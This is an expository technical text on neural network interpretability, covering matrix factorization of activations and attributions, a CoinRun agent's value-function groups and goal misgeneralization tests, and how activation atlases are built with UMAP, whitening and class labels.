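In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the choice of what to factorize depends on the purpose. Groups built from activations describe what the network detected, groups built from gradients describe what would change its output, and groups built from attributions describe what caused the output it gave. One can also balance the three, though the article's demonstration uses activations.

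The invented layer with its ear, dark-shape and wheel channels shows how far the three can differ. Suppose that at every position each unit of ear activation raises the "Labrador retriever" logit by 0.5, each unit of wheel activation lowers it by 0.25, and dark shapes have no effect. The three matrices are then:

| Position | Activations | Gradients | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.25) | (1, 0, 0) |
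| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.25) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 3) | (0.5, 0, −0.25) | (0, 0, −0.75) |
| 4 | (2, 2, 3) | (0.5, 0, −0.25) | (1, 0, −0.75) |

The dark-shape channel, which both activation groups share, vanishes from the other two matrices. The gradients are the same in every row, including the third, where there is no ear. This is correct, since an ear at that position would raise the logit, but it means that a heat map of the gradients doesn't show what the network detected. The same thing happens in mixed5b, the last block of InceptionV1, because the network averages over positions before its final linear layer. The gradient for a class is therefore identical at every position, and factorizing it would only return the class's weights with a flat heat map.

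The attributions leave out channels that fire without affecting the logit and channels that would affect it but don't fire. With a single group, factorizing the activations gives a blend of all three channels, while factorizing the positive attributions gives only the ear channel. This seems to address the worry that squared error favours the most active channels over the most influential ones.

One drawback of factorizing attributions is that they exist only for a chosen output, so "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" would produce different matrices and probably different groups. The notebook could compare the two classes group by group only because its groups came from the activations. The factorization also inherits every error in the attribution estimate. For example, when the later layers compute the smaller of two activations, the estimate wrongly assigns zero to the larger one.

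Gradients and attributions also contain negative numbers, which non-negative factorization cannot handle. The 2018 article mentions only that manipulating the matrix can make standard libraries optimize other objectives. A later method for language models dropped the non-negativity requirement on one of the two factors, and a 2020 study of a game-playing agent, described below, rearranged the matrix.

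### Making groups in neighbouring layers fit together

Olah and his co-authors also wanted to show how groups in one layer feed the groups in the next. If each layer is factorized independently, one group in the earlier layer may feed parts of several groups in the later one. They address this by changing the earlier layer's matrix before factorizing it.

Suppose the later layer already has N groups. For each activation in the earlier layer, one computes its attribution to each of the N groups, then divides the activation into N parts in proportion to the absolute values of those attributions. An activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 becomes 4 and 2. Writing $a_{pi,n}$ for the attribution of channel i at position p to later group n, the new matrix is

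$$A'_{p,(i,n)} = A_{pi}\,\frac{|a_{pi,n}|}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}|a_{pi,m}|}$$

Each channel now has N columns instead of one. With six later groups, the 528 columns of mixed4d become 3,168. The solver factorizes this wider matrix as usual and returns N weights per channel in each group. Adding up those N weights gives an ordinary group with one weight per channel. This works because the parts of each activation add up to the original, so summing each channel's columns in a good approximation of the wide matrix gives an approximation of the original matrix.

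Factorizing the wide matrix tends to put two channels in the same group when they fire at the same positions and also feed the same later group. According to the article, a side effect is that a channel whose attributions differ from place to place tends to be split across groups. For example, suppose a fur channel has an activation of 6 on the dog, where it feeds only a later dog group, and 6 on the cat, where it feeds only a later cat group. In the original matrix the two rows are identical, and one group covers both. In the wide matrix they are (6, 0) and (0, 6), which need two groups. This split might be useful in a diagram of how the network distinguishes dogs from cats, but it uses up one of a handful of groups.

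The formula has two further consequences. The absolute value discards the sign, so attributions of −2 and 1 give the same split as 2 and −1, although their effects on the later groups are opposite. Splitting also reduces a channel's influence on the fit. An activation of 6 contributes 36 to the sum of squares, but split into 4 and 2 it contributes 16 + 4 = 20, and split into six equal parts it contributes only 6. A channel that feeds many later groups therefore counts for less than an equally active channel that feeds one.

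The article is not confident that the device is the best way to define compatibility and says it would be no surprise "if it is superseded". It does not measure how much the device improves the fit between the groups of adjacent layers.

### Stacking many images in one matrix

The other choice is how many images to factorize together. Collins and colleagues stacked the activations of all their images, so n images with 196 positions each gave a matrix with 196n rows and one column per channel. Factorizing this matrix gives one set of channel weights per group and a heat map of each group for each image. Because all the images share the weights, group 2 is the same direction in every image.

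Stacking also allows channels that are inactive in one photograph to appear in the groups. If the harbour photograph's only activation is the 5 on the water channel, factorizing the two stacked photographs into three groups gives ears, wheels and water, with no error. With two groups, the best result is one group for water and one that blends ears, dark shapes and wheels, which leaves a squared error of 14.3. Keeping the ear and wheel groups instead would leave 25. Adding the harbour therefore changes how two groups describe the dog photograph.

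Collins and his co-authors avoided this problem by stacking photographs of the same kind of thing. They tested the method against labelled outlines of objects and scored it by intersection over union, which is the area two regions share as a percentage of the area they cover together. On five sets of 5 to 41 photographs, each set taken on a single occasion, they compared a single group with three specialized methods for finding the common object. After a step that sharpened the coarse heat maps, the group scored 76 on elephants and 70 on the pyramids, ahead of every rival tested. On the Taj Mahal, a gymnast and the Statue of Liberty, it scored 51, 52 and 62, while the best rival on each scored at least 91. Collins and his co-authors call the method comparable with its rivals, which is generous for those three sets.

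A larger test used 20 classes of everyday photographs, with 69 to 2,008 images per class. To succeed, a box drawn around the largest blob in the heat map had to overlap a labelled box by more than half. A single group succeeded on 42.87 per cent of images on average, just above the best earlier method at 41.97. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for cats to 4 per cent for chairs.

Over repeated runs from different starting points, the groups matched labelled parts best when the researchers used three to five of them. Some groups did not correspond to labelled parts. With three groups, the motorbike photographs produced one group for the tops of wheels and another for the bottoms. With four, a group for people appeared, because 60 per cent of the photographs included a person. The groups thus describe the collection of images as well as the network. For three groups on cows and horses,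 the researchers named the groups after looking at only five of about 140 images. The names held up well enough for the cow's head to score 40.5, compared with 41.6 for a supervised method built to find parts.

These scores show that shared directions can match the same part of an animal in many photographs, which a group from a single image cannot establish. They do not show that later layers use those directions, because nobody changed the activations and measured the effect on the network's output.

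McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied the stacked method to a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Each block of AlphaZero's network has 256 channels at each of the board's 64 squares, so 10,000 randomly chosen inputs gave a matrix with 640,000 rows. They chose 36 factors for each of 20 blocks, or 720 in all. Once the factors were fixed, they could calculate heat maps for any new chess position without factorizing again.

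Some factors matched recognizable calculations. In the first block, one factor marked squares that a piece could reach along a diagonal in one direction. It covered at most three squares, because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. In the third block, one factor was darker on squares that more of the opponent's pieces could move to. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

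Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggested that they might have used the wrong number of factors, that the patterns might be too complex to understand without the earlier layers, or that positions in the network might no longer correspond to squares on the board. The last possibility matters for every heat map, because drawing a factor over the board assumes this correspondence. The architecture encourages an activation at the e4 position to concern the pieces around e4, but doesn't require it. The researchers also warned that an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. They reported that their interpretations held in most of the randomly chosen positions, but they did not run such a test on the factors.

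### Factorizing a game-playing agent

Hilton, Cammarata and three colleagues, including Carter and Olah, tested some of their factors in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. The agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, circular saws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates every level at random, and the coin is the only source of reward.

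The network receives a single image of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory. It outputs a policy, which is a set of probabilities for nine possible actions, and a value function, which estimates how likely the agent is to complete the level, with a small discount for each step it will take. After about 2 billion steps of training, the agent failed about 1 level in 200.

Beyond the first layer of this network, feature visualization produced featureless clouds of colour. Changing the image transformations, penalizing extreme colours or optimizing for combinations of channels did not help. The researchers suspected that the agent relies on small configurations of pixels that work in the game but behave unpredictably elsewhere. They therefore identified each direction by the patches of game images that excited it most. They acknowledged that such patches can mislead by including things that tend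 to accompany the true cause.

#### Activations against attributions

The researchers first sampled a few thousand game images and factorized the stacked activations of layer 2b, which has 32 channels and is the third of five convolutional layers. They then labelled 16 directions by hand, some with a single object, such as a coin, and others with a mixture, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

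The researchers then factorized the attributions to the value function, and found that this worked better when they wanted only a few groups. Four groups from the attributions corresponded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The first four groups from the activations corresponded to less important things. This agrees with the argument for attributions in the 2018 article, though the evidence is the researchers' own judgement of the labels.

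Their attribution method was integrated gradients. Instead of taking the gradient only at the actual activations, it averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to those activations and multiplies the average by the activations:

$$\text{attribution} = h \circ \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha h)\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the value as a function of the layer's activations h. In the earlier example of ReLU(h − 1) with h = 3, activation times gradient gave 3 for an output of 2. Along the path, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so integrated gradients gives 3 × 2/3 = 2. The attributions always add up to the difference between the value at the actual activations and the value at zero. The researchers approximated the integral with ten points, which in this example would give 2.1. In the earlier example where the output is the smaller of two activations, 3 and 2, integrated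 gradients still gives zero to the first activation because it is larger than the second along the entire path.

The researchers handled negative attributions by splitting the positive and negative parts into two non-negative matrices and stacking them vertically. In the invented layer, the row (1, 0, −0.75) becomes (1, 0, 0) in the upper half and (0, 0, 0.75) in the lower half. Each group still has one weight per channel, but it now has two heat maps per image, one for positive attributions and one for negative. The researchers noted that one could instead place the halves side by side, which would give each channel separate weights for positive and negative attributions.

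Whether the factorization used activations or attributions, the directions came out close to one-hot, with nearly all of each direction's weight on one channel. The method was intended to find combinations of channels, but here it mostly selected important individual ones. The layer had only 32 channels, and the researchers had simplified the architecture for interpretability, so the result is weak evidence of how concentrated the groups would be in the 528 channels of mixed4d.

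The resulting interface shows a video of the agent playing, with coloured circles where each group raises or lowers the value. It helped explain some failures and errors. In one case, the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape for a coin. In another, it dropped from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a saw. During such unusual frames, a large share of the attribution often lay outside the groups, and the interface displayed this share as a separate remainder.

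#### Blinding the agent

Hilton's team then checked two of the groups by editing the network. If v is a group's direction, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes whatever part of an activation vector lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers applied P to the weights of the next layer, so that it could no longer receive the group's signal. Because the directions were nearly one-hot, this was almost the same as disconnecting one channel. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that failed for each reason:

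| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edit for saws made collisions with saws about 34 times as common and had no visible effect on the other causes of failure. The edit for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, from 12 levels to 97. The researchers noted that enemies can change direction, which may account for this. Both results are much stronger evidence than a label on a set of image patches, because the groups predicted which mistakes the edited agent would make.

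Making the saws invisible (the bottom row of the table) raised failures by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised them by 12.39, about two fifths as much. Repeated edits reached only about half the effect of invisible saws before other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways to detect saws, and the group labelled "saw" accounts for only part of the agent's response to them.

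#### Variety in training and the ratings

Levels in CoinRun vary in layout, while the graphics and basic rules stay the same. The researchers could interpret features only in the layer that identified objects, which is the level at which the game varies. They proposed a diversity hypothesis, according to which interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. To test it, they trained two agents on each of seven different numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features of each agent without being shown how many levels it had trained on. The ratings depended on how consistently a feature focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. Averaging the published figures gives:

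| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) | Range of the four ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels. Those trained on few levels appeared to have memorized them, and their features often focused on irrelevant background objects. The trend is clear, but individual ratings are not very reliable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers admitted that a rater could guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graph, and that they had stopped rating once the trend seemed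 clear. They described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

### What the agent did when the coin moved

The interface showed a neuron group that detected coins and raised the value estimate, but this did not establish that the agent was seeking the coin, because the coin was at the far right end of every level it had trained on. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained similar agents and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Koch, Langosco and colleagues also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it did the same.

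A later version of the paper examined the value function of the group's own agents separately from the policy. Across 950 images, the value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The value was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Its actions fitted "move right" better than "reach the wall", so someone who understood the value function correctly would still have been wrong about the agent's behaviour. An interface based on attributions to the value has this limitation because the agent does not use the value to choose its actions.

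The number of coins collected is a poor guide to what the agent is pursuing, because a randomly placed coin is often on the way to the right. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was more skilled at avoiding hazards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original finding and also found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. Koch's team also found that moving the coin in 2 to 11 per cent of training levels helped.

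The 2020 article had already described the ambiguity that made this mistake possible. Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 per cent there, the network can add 1 per cent for each, or 3 per cent for the coin and −1 per cent for the wall, with almost the same result on those levels. Attribution shows which of these sums the network uses, but finding out what the network would do if the coin and the wall were in different places requires separating them. According to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Atrey and others had similarly argued in 2019 that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network, are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour without experiments that change the situation.

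When Koch's group applied the interface to the altered game, the coin generally no longer raised the value, and no single neuron group detected coins in all surroundings. This result is harder to interpret than the behaviour. The altered game came from a slightly different edition of CoinRun, and Koch's group used it both to find the directions and to calculate the attributions. The coin direction might have lost its influence, or only become too weak to be among the few groups the factorization returned.

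The edits reported in the 2020 study covered saws and enemies but not coins. Removing the coin direction and running the agent on ordinary levels would have been an easy way to test whether it was looking for coins. An agent that runs to the right would probably have kept reaching the end and collecting the coin there, which would have cast doubt on that idea without anyone having to move a coin.

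## Building an activation atlas

Factorizing the activations from many photographs together gives directions that apply across images, but each direction captures only part of a layer's activation at any position. An activation atlas uses whole activation vectors instead. The 2019 paper "Activation Atlas" collects a very large number of these vectors and arranges them on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. It then divides the map into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell and makes a picture of each average.

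*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the full procedure with a million vectors per layer. A Lucid notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, carries out a smaller version for mixed4c, a block in the middle of InceptionV1, with these settings:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100,000 vectors of 512 channels | Which combinations of channels can appear |
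| Distance | Cosine | What counts as similar |
| Neighbours | 20 | How many similar vectors attract each one |
| Minimum distance | 0.01 | How tightly points may pack together |
| Grid | 20 by 20 | How many vectors share a picture |
| Smallest cell drawn | 11 vectors | Which cells stay blank |
| Picture | 80 by 80 pixels, 512 steps | Detail and computing time |

### Collecting the vectors

Carter and his co-authors ran one million randomly chosen images from the ImageNet training set through the network. From each image they kept the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges, where the padding around the image affects the activations. Keeping all 196 positions in mixed4c would have produced 196 million vectors, many of them nearly the same.

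An atlas can show only combinations that occur in the sample, so a different collection of photographs would give a different atlas. Carter's team used the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognize. They found that a sample of 100,000 vectors was often enough.

Small or uncommon features can still be missing from the atlas. Ignoring the rule about edges, a feature that appears in 1 per cent of photographs and covers two of the 196 positions would be sampled about ten times in 100,000 images (100,000 × 0.01 × 2/196). Even if all ten vectors landed in one otherwise empty cell, the notebook would leave it blank, because it draws only cells with more than ten. A million images would include the feature about a hundred times.

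### Arranging them on a map

Each vector in mixed4c is a point in 512-dimensional space. Both t-SNE and the newer UMAP can place such points on a flat map, and Carter's team considered both reasonable choices. They are designed to keep near neighbours together but don't preserve most of the larger distances.

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, turned distances into probabilities. Each point gets a bell curve centred on it, and other points are probable neighbours if they fall under the high part of the curve. The user chooses the "perplexity", roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the width of each curve adjusts to match. The method then calculates neighbour probabilities for the flat map in a similar way, with a curve that falls off more slowly, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible.

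UMAP starts from a network of links. According to *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, it first finds the k nearest neighbours of each point i and gives the link to neighbour j the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\Big)$$

Here d is the distance between the two points, ρ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, and σ is a scale chosen so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. With 20 neighbours, the weights add up to 4.32, of which the nearest neighbour always contributes 1 and the other 19 contribute 3.32. The link between two points can have a different weight when calculated from each point, and UMAP combines the two weights, a and b, as a + b − ab, so weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6.

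UMAP then places the points on the plane in a starting layout calculated from the links, and moves them in small steps. It pulls linked points together in proportion to the weight of the link. Each time it pulls one point toward another, it also pushes that point away from a few points chosen at random, five in the notebook. With 100,000 points on the map, UMAP may never directly push apart two points that have nothing in common.

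The notebook measures the distance between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The vectors (4,0) and (8,0) are at distance 0 because the second is the same pattern at twice the strength. The notebook applies UMAP to the original activations, before the whitening described below.

UMAP's main practical advantage is speed. In the UMAP paper's benchmarks, UMAP arranged 200,000 word vectors of 300 numbers each in 6 minutes, while a standard t-SNE program took 4.7 hours. Carter's team generally got better results from t-SNE for atlases restricted to one class, and suspected this was because the data were much sparser.

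### Averaging each cell

The notebook divides the map of 100,000 sampled vectors into 400 cells, an average of 250 vectors per cell. The points form an irregular shape that leaves some cells empty, so the occupied cells average more than 250. Leaving out cells with ten vectors or fewer discards at most 4,000 vectors, or 4 per cent of the sample.

Before drawing the grid, the notebook sets the edges of the map a little beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles of the points' coordinates and moves any point outside those edges onto them. Cells along the border can therefore contain vectors that were far apart even in UMAP's layout.

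The average uses the original activations, so longer vectors affect it more, although length didn't affect their placement on the map. Suppose a cell contains nine vectors of (1,0) and one of (0,20). The average is (0.9, 2), which points mostly along the second channel, even though nine of the ten positions activated only the first. Scaling every vector to the same length before averaging would avoid this, but the notebook doesn't do so.

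### Drawing the average

The usual objective of feature visualization, the dot product h · v, has a weakness when v is an averaged vector. In *TopoAct*, which reuses the atlas objective, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) explain that the activations with the largest dot product can include a large component at right angles to v. An image optimized this way can strongly excite channels that v barely involves.

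Carter and his co-authors multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v:

$$(h \cdot v)\,\cos^n(h,v) = \frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^n}$$

Suppose the average is v = (2,2), one image gives activations of (9,1) and another gives (4,4). The dot products are 20 and 16, so the first image scores higher on the plain objective, even though it hardly excites the second channel. The cosines are 0.78 and 1. Multiplying each dot product by its cosine to the power n, with n = 4, gives 7.4 and 16, so the second image now scores higher. A larger n gives more weight to matching the mixture of channels relative to their overall strength.

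The notebook uses n = 4 and replaces any cosine term below 0.1 with 0.1. This presumably keeps the optimization moving at the start, when the image is still noise and its activations have little to do with v. However, the code takes the mean of the 512 products instead of their sum, and it divides by the length of h but not by the length of the target vector. The term is therefore the cosine multiplied by the target's length and divided by 512. If the target's length is below about 51, the term never reaches 0.1, whatever the angle, and the objective reduces to the plain dot product. The notebook doesn't print these lengths, so its output doesn't show how often the cosine term had any effect.

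The objective uses only the centre position of the layer. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Reinbold and Westermann, 2020) points out that feature visualization doesn't generally produce an image with exactly the requested activations. Each picture in an atlas therefore approximates an average.

### Whitening

Carter and his co-authors also found that "whitening the activation space to unstretch it" could improve the pictures. Some channels fire much more strongly than others, and many fire together, so the cloud of activation vectors is long in some directions and thin in others. Whitening rescales the space so that the cloud is equally wide in every direction.

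If A is the table of sampled activations, with N rows of 512 numbers, the notebook calculates

$$S = \Big(\frac{A^\top A}{N}\Big)^{-1}$$

and replaces the target v with Sv. An invented sample with two channels shows the effect. Half of its vectors are (4,2) and half are (2,4), so

$$\frac{A^\top A}{N} = \begin{pmatrix}10&8\\8&10\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{36}\begin{pmatrix}10&-8\\-8&10\end{pmatrix}$$

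Suppose the cell to draw has an average activation of (4,2). Without whitening, an image with activations (4,2) has a dot product of 20 with this target, and an image with activations (2,4) scores 16, almost as much. Whitening changes the target to (0.67, −0.33) and the scores to 2 and 0. It gives less weight to what the two kinds of vector share, the firing of both channels, and more to how they differ. The mean square is 18 along the shared direction (1,1) and 2 along (1,−1), so whitening reduces the weight of the first by a factor of nine relative to the second.

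Most descriptions of whitening start from the covariance matrix, which measures how channels vary together around their averages (Feucht, 2026, *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*). The notebook doesn't subtract the averages, and activations in this network are never negative, so the notebook's matrix mostly reflects the overall level at which channels fire together. Much of the effect of S is to discount that level.

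The notebook's code whitens the target with S but measures its angle to the unwhitened h. In the example, an image with activations (4,2), exactly the average it is supposed to represent, has a cosine of 0.6 with the whitened target, while an image with activations (5,0) has a cosine of 0.89. The angle term therefore favours an image in which only the first channel fires, which exaggerates what sets the cell apart. If the code whitened both vectors, (4,2) would have the maximum cosine of 1.

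Exaggeration of this kind might be one reason whitened pictures are easier to recognize, but the article didn't test any explanation and says that the benefit of whitening is not yet fully understood. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) studied whitening for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. It attributes the benefit to a change in the optimization landscape, meaning how the quality of a solution varies as the learned directions change. That explanation may not carry over to an atlas, which optimizes pixels with the directions already fixed.

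### Attaching class labels

Many cells in the published atlases are labelled with a class name, such as "sandbar". Carter's team calculated the attribution of each of the million vectors to all 1,000 classes, using the activation-times-gradient estimate and the smoothed gradients for pooling from 2018. They averaged these attributions over the vectors in each cell and labelled the cell with the class that had the highest average. The simplified notebook omits this step.

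A vector's attribution depends on the rest of the photograph, because later layers combine the vector with what the network detected elsewhere. A patch of brown fur might add 1 to the "Labrador retriever" logit in a photograph with floppy ears and subtract 0.9 in one with a cat's face. Its average attribution over the two photographs would be 0.05. Carter and his co-authors reported that in early layers, which detect textures and simple patterns, the average attributions are very small and the top classes are "fairly arbitrary".

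Even a cell in an early layer gets a label, because one of the 1,000 averages has to be the largest. If the averages were independent random noise around zero, the largest would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. The label alone doesn't show whether the class's average was largest by a wide margin or by chance, so readers also need the size of the attribution.

Another difference is that the label comes from the average of the separate attributions, whereas the picture comes from the average vector. Suppose a cell contains the vector (4,0) from one photograph and (0,4) from another, and the gradients of some class are (1,0) in the first photograph and (0,1) in the second. Each vector has an attribution of 4, so the average is 4. But the dot product of the average vector, (2,2), and the average gradient, (0.5, 0.5), is only 2. In mixed5b the two calculations agree, because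 the gradient is the same for every photograph.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes a "Feature Attribution Atlas" that uses attributions to arrange the map itself, placing images according to how each channel in a layer contributed to one chosen feature. The method averages the attribution vectors in each cell, draws a picture from the average, feeds the picture back into the network, and colours its border by how strongly the feature responds. The 2019 article could have included a similar check by comparing each picture's activations with the average activations used to draw it.

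### Averages that match no photograph

Suppose half the vectors in a cell are (4,0), from positions showing floppy ears, and half are (0,4), from positions showing wheels. Their average is (2,2), so feature visualization will look for an image that excites both channels equally. The picture will probably combine ears and wheels, although no photograph in the sample produced that combination. A cell in which every vector was (2,2) would have the same picture, but there each position would have activated both channels.

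Comparing the average length of a cell's vectors with the length of their average would help to tell the two cases apart. In the mixed cell, the vectors have an average length of 4, but their average, (2,2), has a length of 2.83, or 71 per cent of 4. If all the vectors pointed the same way, the two lengths would be equal. The 2019 article gives no such figures for its cells.

Under the cosine distance, (4,0) and (0,4) are as far apart as two vectors without negative numbers can be, so UMAP ought to separate them. One reason it might not is that a flat map has too little room. Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that ten dimensions can hold 11 equally distant points, whereas a plane can hold only three. Methods of this family must therefore misplace some points, and van der Maaten and Hinton's method, t-SNE, penalizes separating near neighbours much more than placing unrelated points together.

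UMAP also links every point to its nearest neighbour with the full weight of 1, however far away that neighbour is. This pulls a vector unlike anything else in the sample towards its nearest neighbour, and the two may then be averaged together. Even in a good map, only a narrow gap may separate two distinct clusters. A grid line will follow that gap only by chance, so one cell may average vectors from both clusters.

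Rathore and colleagues warned that averaging in the flat layout may introduce errors because the layout distorts neighbourhoods. They looked for such distortions in mixed4c using their own method, described below, and found a set of vectors that split into two branches, one for animals' legs and one for human faces. On UMAP and t-SNE maps of the layer, those vectors were scattered over the whole map. However, their method sorts vectors by length first, while the atlas notebook ignores length. The scattering shows that the two methods group vectors differently, and only part of that difference may be UMAP's error.

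### Grid size and settings

Carter and his co-authors compared choosing a grid to choosing histogram bins, where a bad choice can hide important features in the averages. With a million vectors, a 20-by-20 grid has an average of 2,500 vectors per cell, and a 100-by-100 grid has 100. The finer grid mixes fewer unrelated vectors in each cell but requires 10,000 pictures instead of 400. In some of the published atlases, the grid becomes finer as the reader zooms in. A finer grid can't separate unrelated features, such as ears and wheels, if the map has put them in the same place.

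The number of neighbours has a similar trade-off. According to *UMAP*, small values preserve fine detail but lose some of the broad picture, and large values do the reverse. *UMAP* calls the minimum distance an essentially aesthetic parameter, which makes sense for a scatter plot, but in an atlas this distance also affects which vectors share a cell and therefore what the pictures show.

UMAP's layouts also differ from run to run because the algorithm uses random sampling and the notebook doesn't fix the random seed. Carter's team acknowledged that the result can be very sensitive to the settings and that UMAP and t-SNE could give different atlases. They published no comparison of repeated runs, so it is unclear which features of an atlas would reappear in a second run.

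Readers should also interpret positions on the map cautiously. The UMAP paper warns that the axes of a UMAP layout have no specific meaning and that the method can find structure in pure noise. The paper recommends PCA or non-negative matrix factorization when interpretability is critical.

In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) made an atlas of an untrained network as a control, using code based on Lucid and a 15-by-15 grid. The map had no clusters and the pictures were not interpretable, although images of similar colours did end up near one another. The recognizable pictures in other atlases therefore depend on what the network learned. A trained network's atlas may still contain mixed cells, since those depend on the layout.

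The same study offers some support for visualizing combinations of neurons, though it relies on judgements by eye about small networks. It compared two networks trained on handwritten digits, with 20 and 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output. Both classified 99.0 per cent of the test digits correctly. In the wide network, pictures of randomly chosen single neurons were not interpretable, but the atlas had separate areas for 4s with closed tops and 7s with a crossing line. In the narrow network, single neurons and atlas cells seemed equally easy to interpret.

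### Cost, and comparing one atlas with another

Carter's team reports that making an atlas takes between several minutes and several hours. The notebook uses most of its computation to generate the pictures. It loads stored activations, so it doesn't need to run any photographs through the network, but 400 pictures at 512 steps each require 204,800 passes of an 80-by-80-pixel image forward and back through the network. A 100-by-100 grid would require about five million passes.

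Each layer needs its own atlas, and two atlases can't be linked. Similar features appear at unrelated locations because UMAP arranges each layer separately. A reader who finds fur in the top left of the mixed4c atlas has to search for it again in mixed4d. Atlases of two slightly different networks are just as hard to compare, and "Activation Atlas" gives this as one reason why atlases were not yet much help to researchers trying to improve a model.

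*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to make maps of different layers easier to compare. It embeds the activations of 9,984 test images separately for each layer, with one point per image. Each image starts at the same coordinates in every layer's map, so the reader can compare where it ends up. These starting coordinates come from applying UMAP to the images themselves. Doing the same for an atlas would require the same photographs and the same positions in each layer. That should be possible for mixed4a to mixed4e, which all have 14 by 14 positions, but not directly for blocks with finer or coarser grids.

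### Why not clustering

Clustering sorts vectors into groups directly in the original space, without first making a flat map and dividing it with a grid. The best-known method, k-means, starts with k centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until the results barely change. For the ears and wheels, two centres would end up at (4,0) and (0,4), and the false average (2,2) would appear only if k were too small.

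Carter and his co-authors acknowledged that k-means places its centres close to clusters of real activations, which their own method doesn't guarantee. They tried k-means, spherical k-means (which compares vectors by angle) and DBSCAN (which looks for dense regions of points), but found the resulting pictures "subjectively worse and less interpretable". They also wanted a map whose features stay in place as readers zoom in and the cells become smaller, which separate clusters don't provide.

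The second reason follows from the purpose of the atlas. The first is weaker, because the article doesn't report how many clusters the team used, who judged the pictures or how many they compared. A clear picture also doesn't show that the average represents its vectors well. The mixture (2,2) might produce a clear picture of an ear beside a wheel, while a group of nearly identical vectors might produce a blur if the layer detects something people have no name for. The article leaves the choice between clustering and its own method open.

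Rathore and colleagues developed an alternative that clusters in the original space. They collected 300,000 vectors per layer, one random position per image, and sorted them by length into 70 overlapping ranges. They then ran DBSCAN within each range and linked any two clusters that shared vectors. This produces a network that can have branches and loops, with a picture of each cluster's average.

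This avoids the distortions of a flat map, but some of its averages are also mixtures. In mixed5a, a cluster of 398 vectors was at the fork between a branch for birds and a branch for mammals, and the picture of its average seemed to combine the left profile of a bird's face with the right profile of a dog's. Another cluster, in mixed4d, included foxes, Siamese cats and hogs, and its picture was a blend of colours and textures that Rathore and colleagues couldn't assign to any part of an animal.

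## Reading an atlas and testing what it suggests

Carter and his co-authors read their atlas of mixed4c region by region, naming what neighbouring pictures had in common. They then used a few of the stranger pictures to predict mistakes the network would make, and tested those predictions on altered photographs.

### Regions of the map at mixed4c

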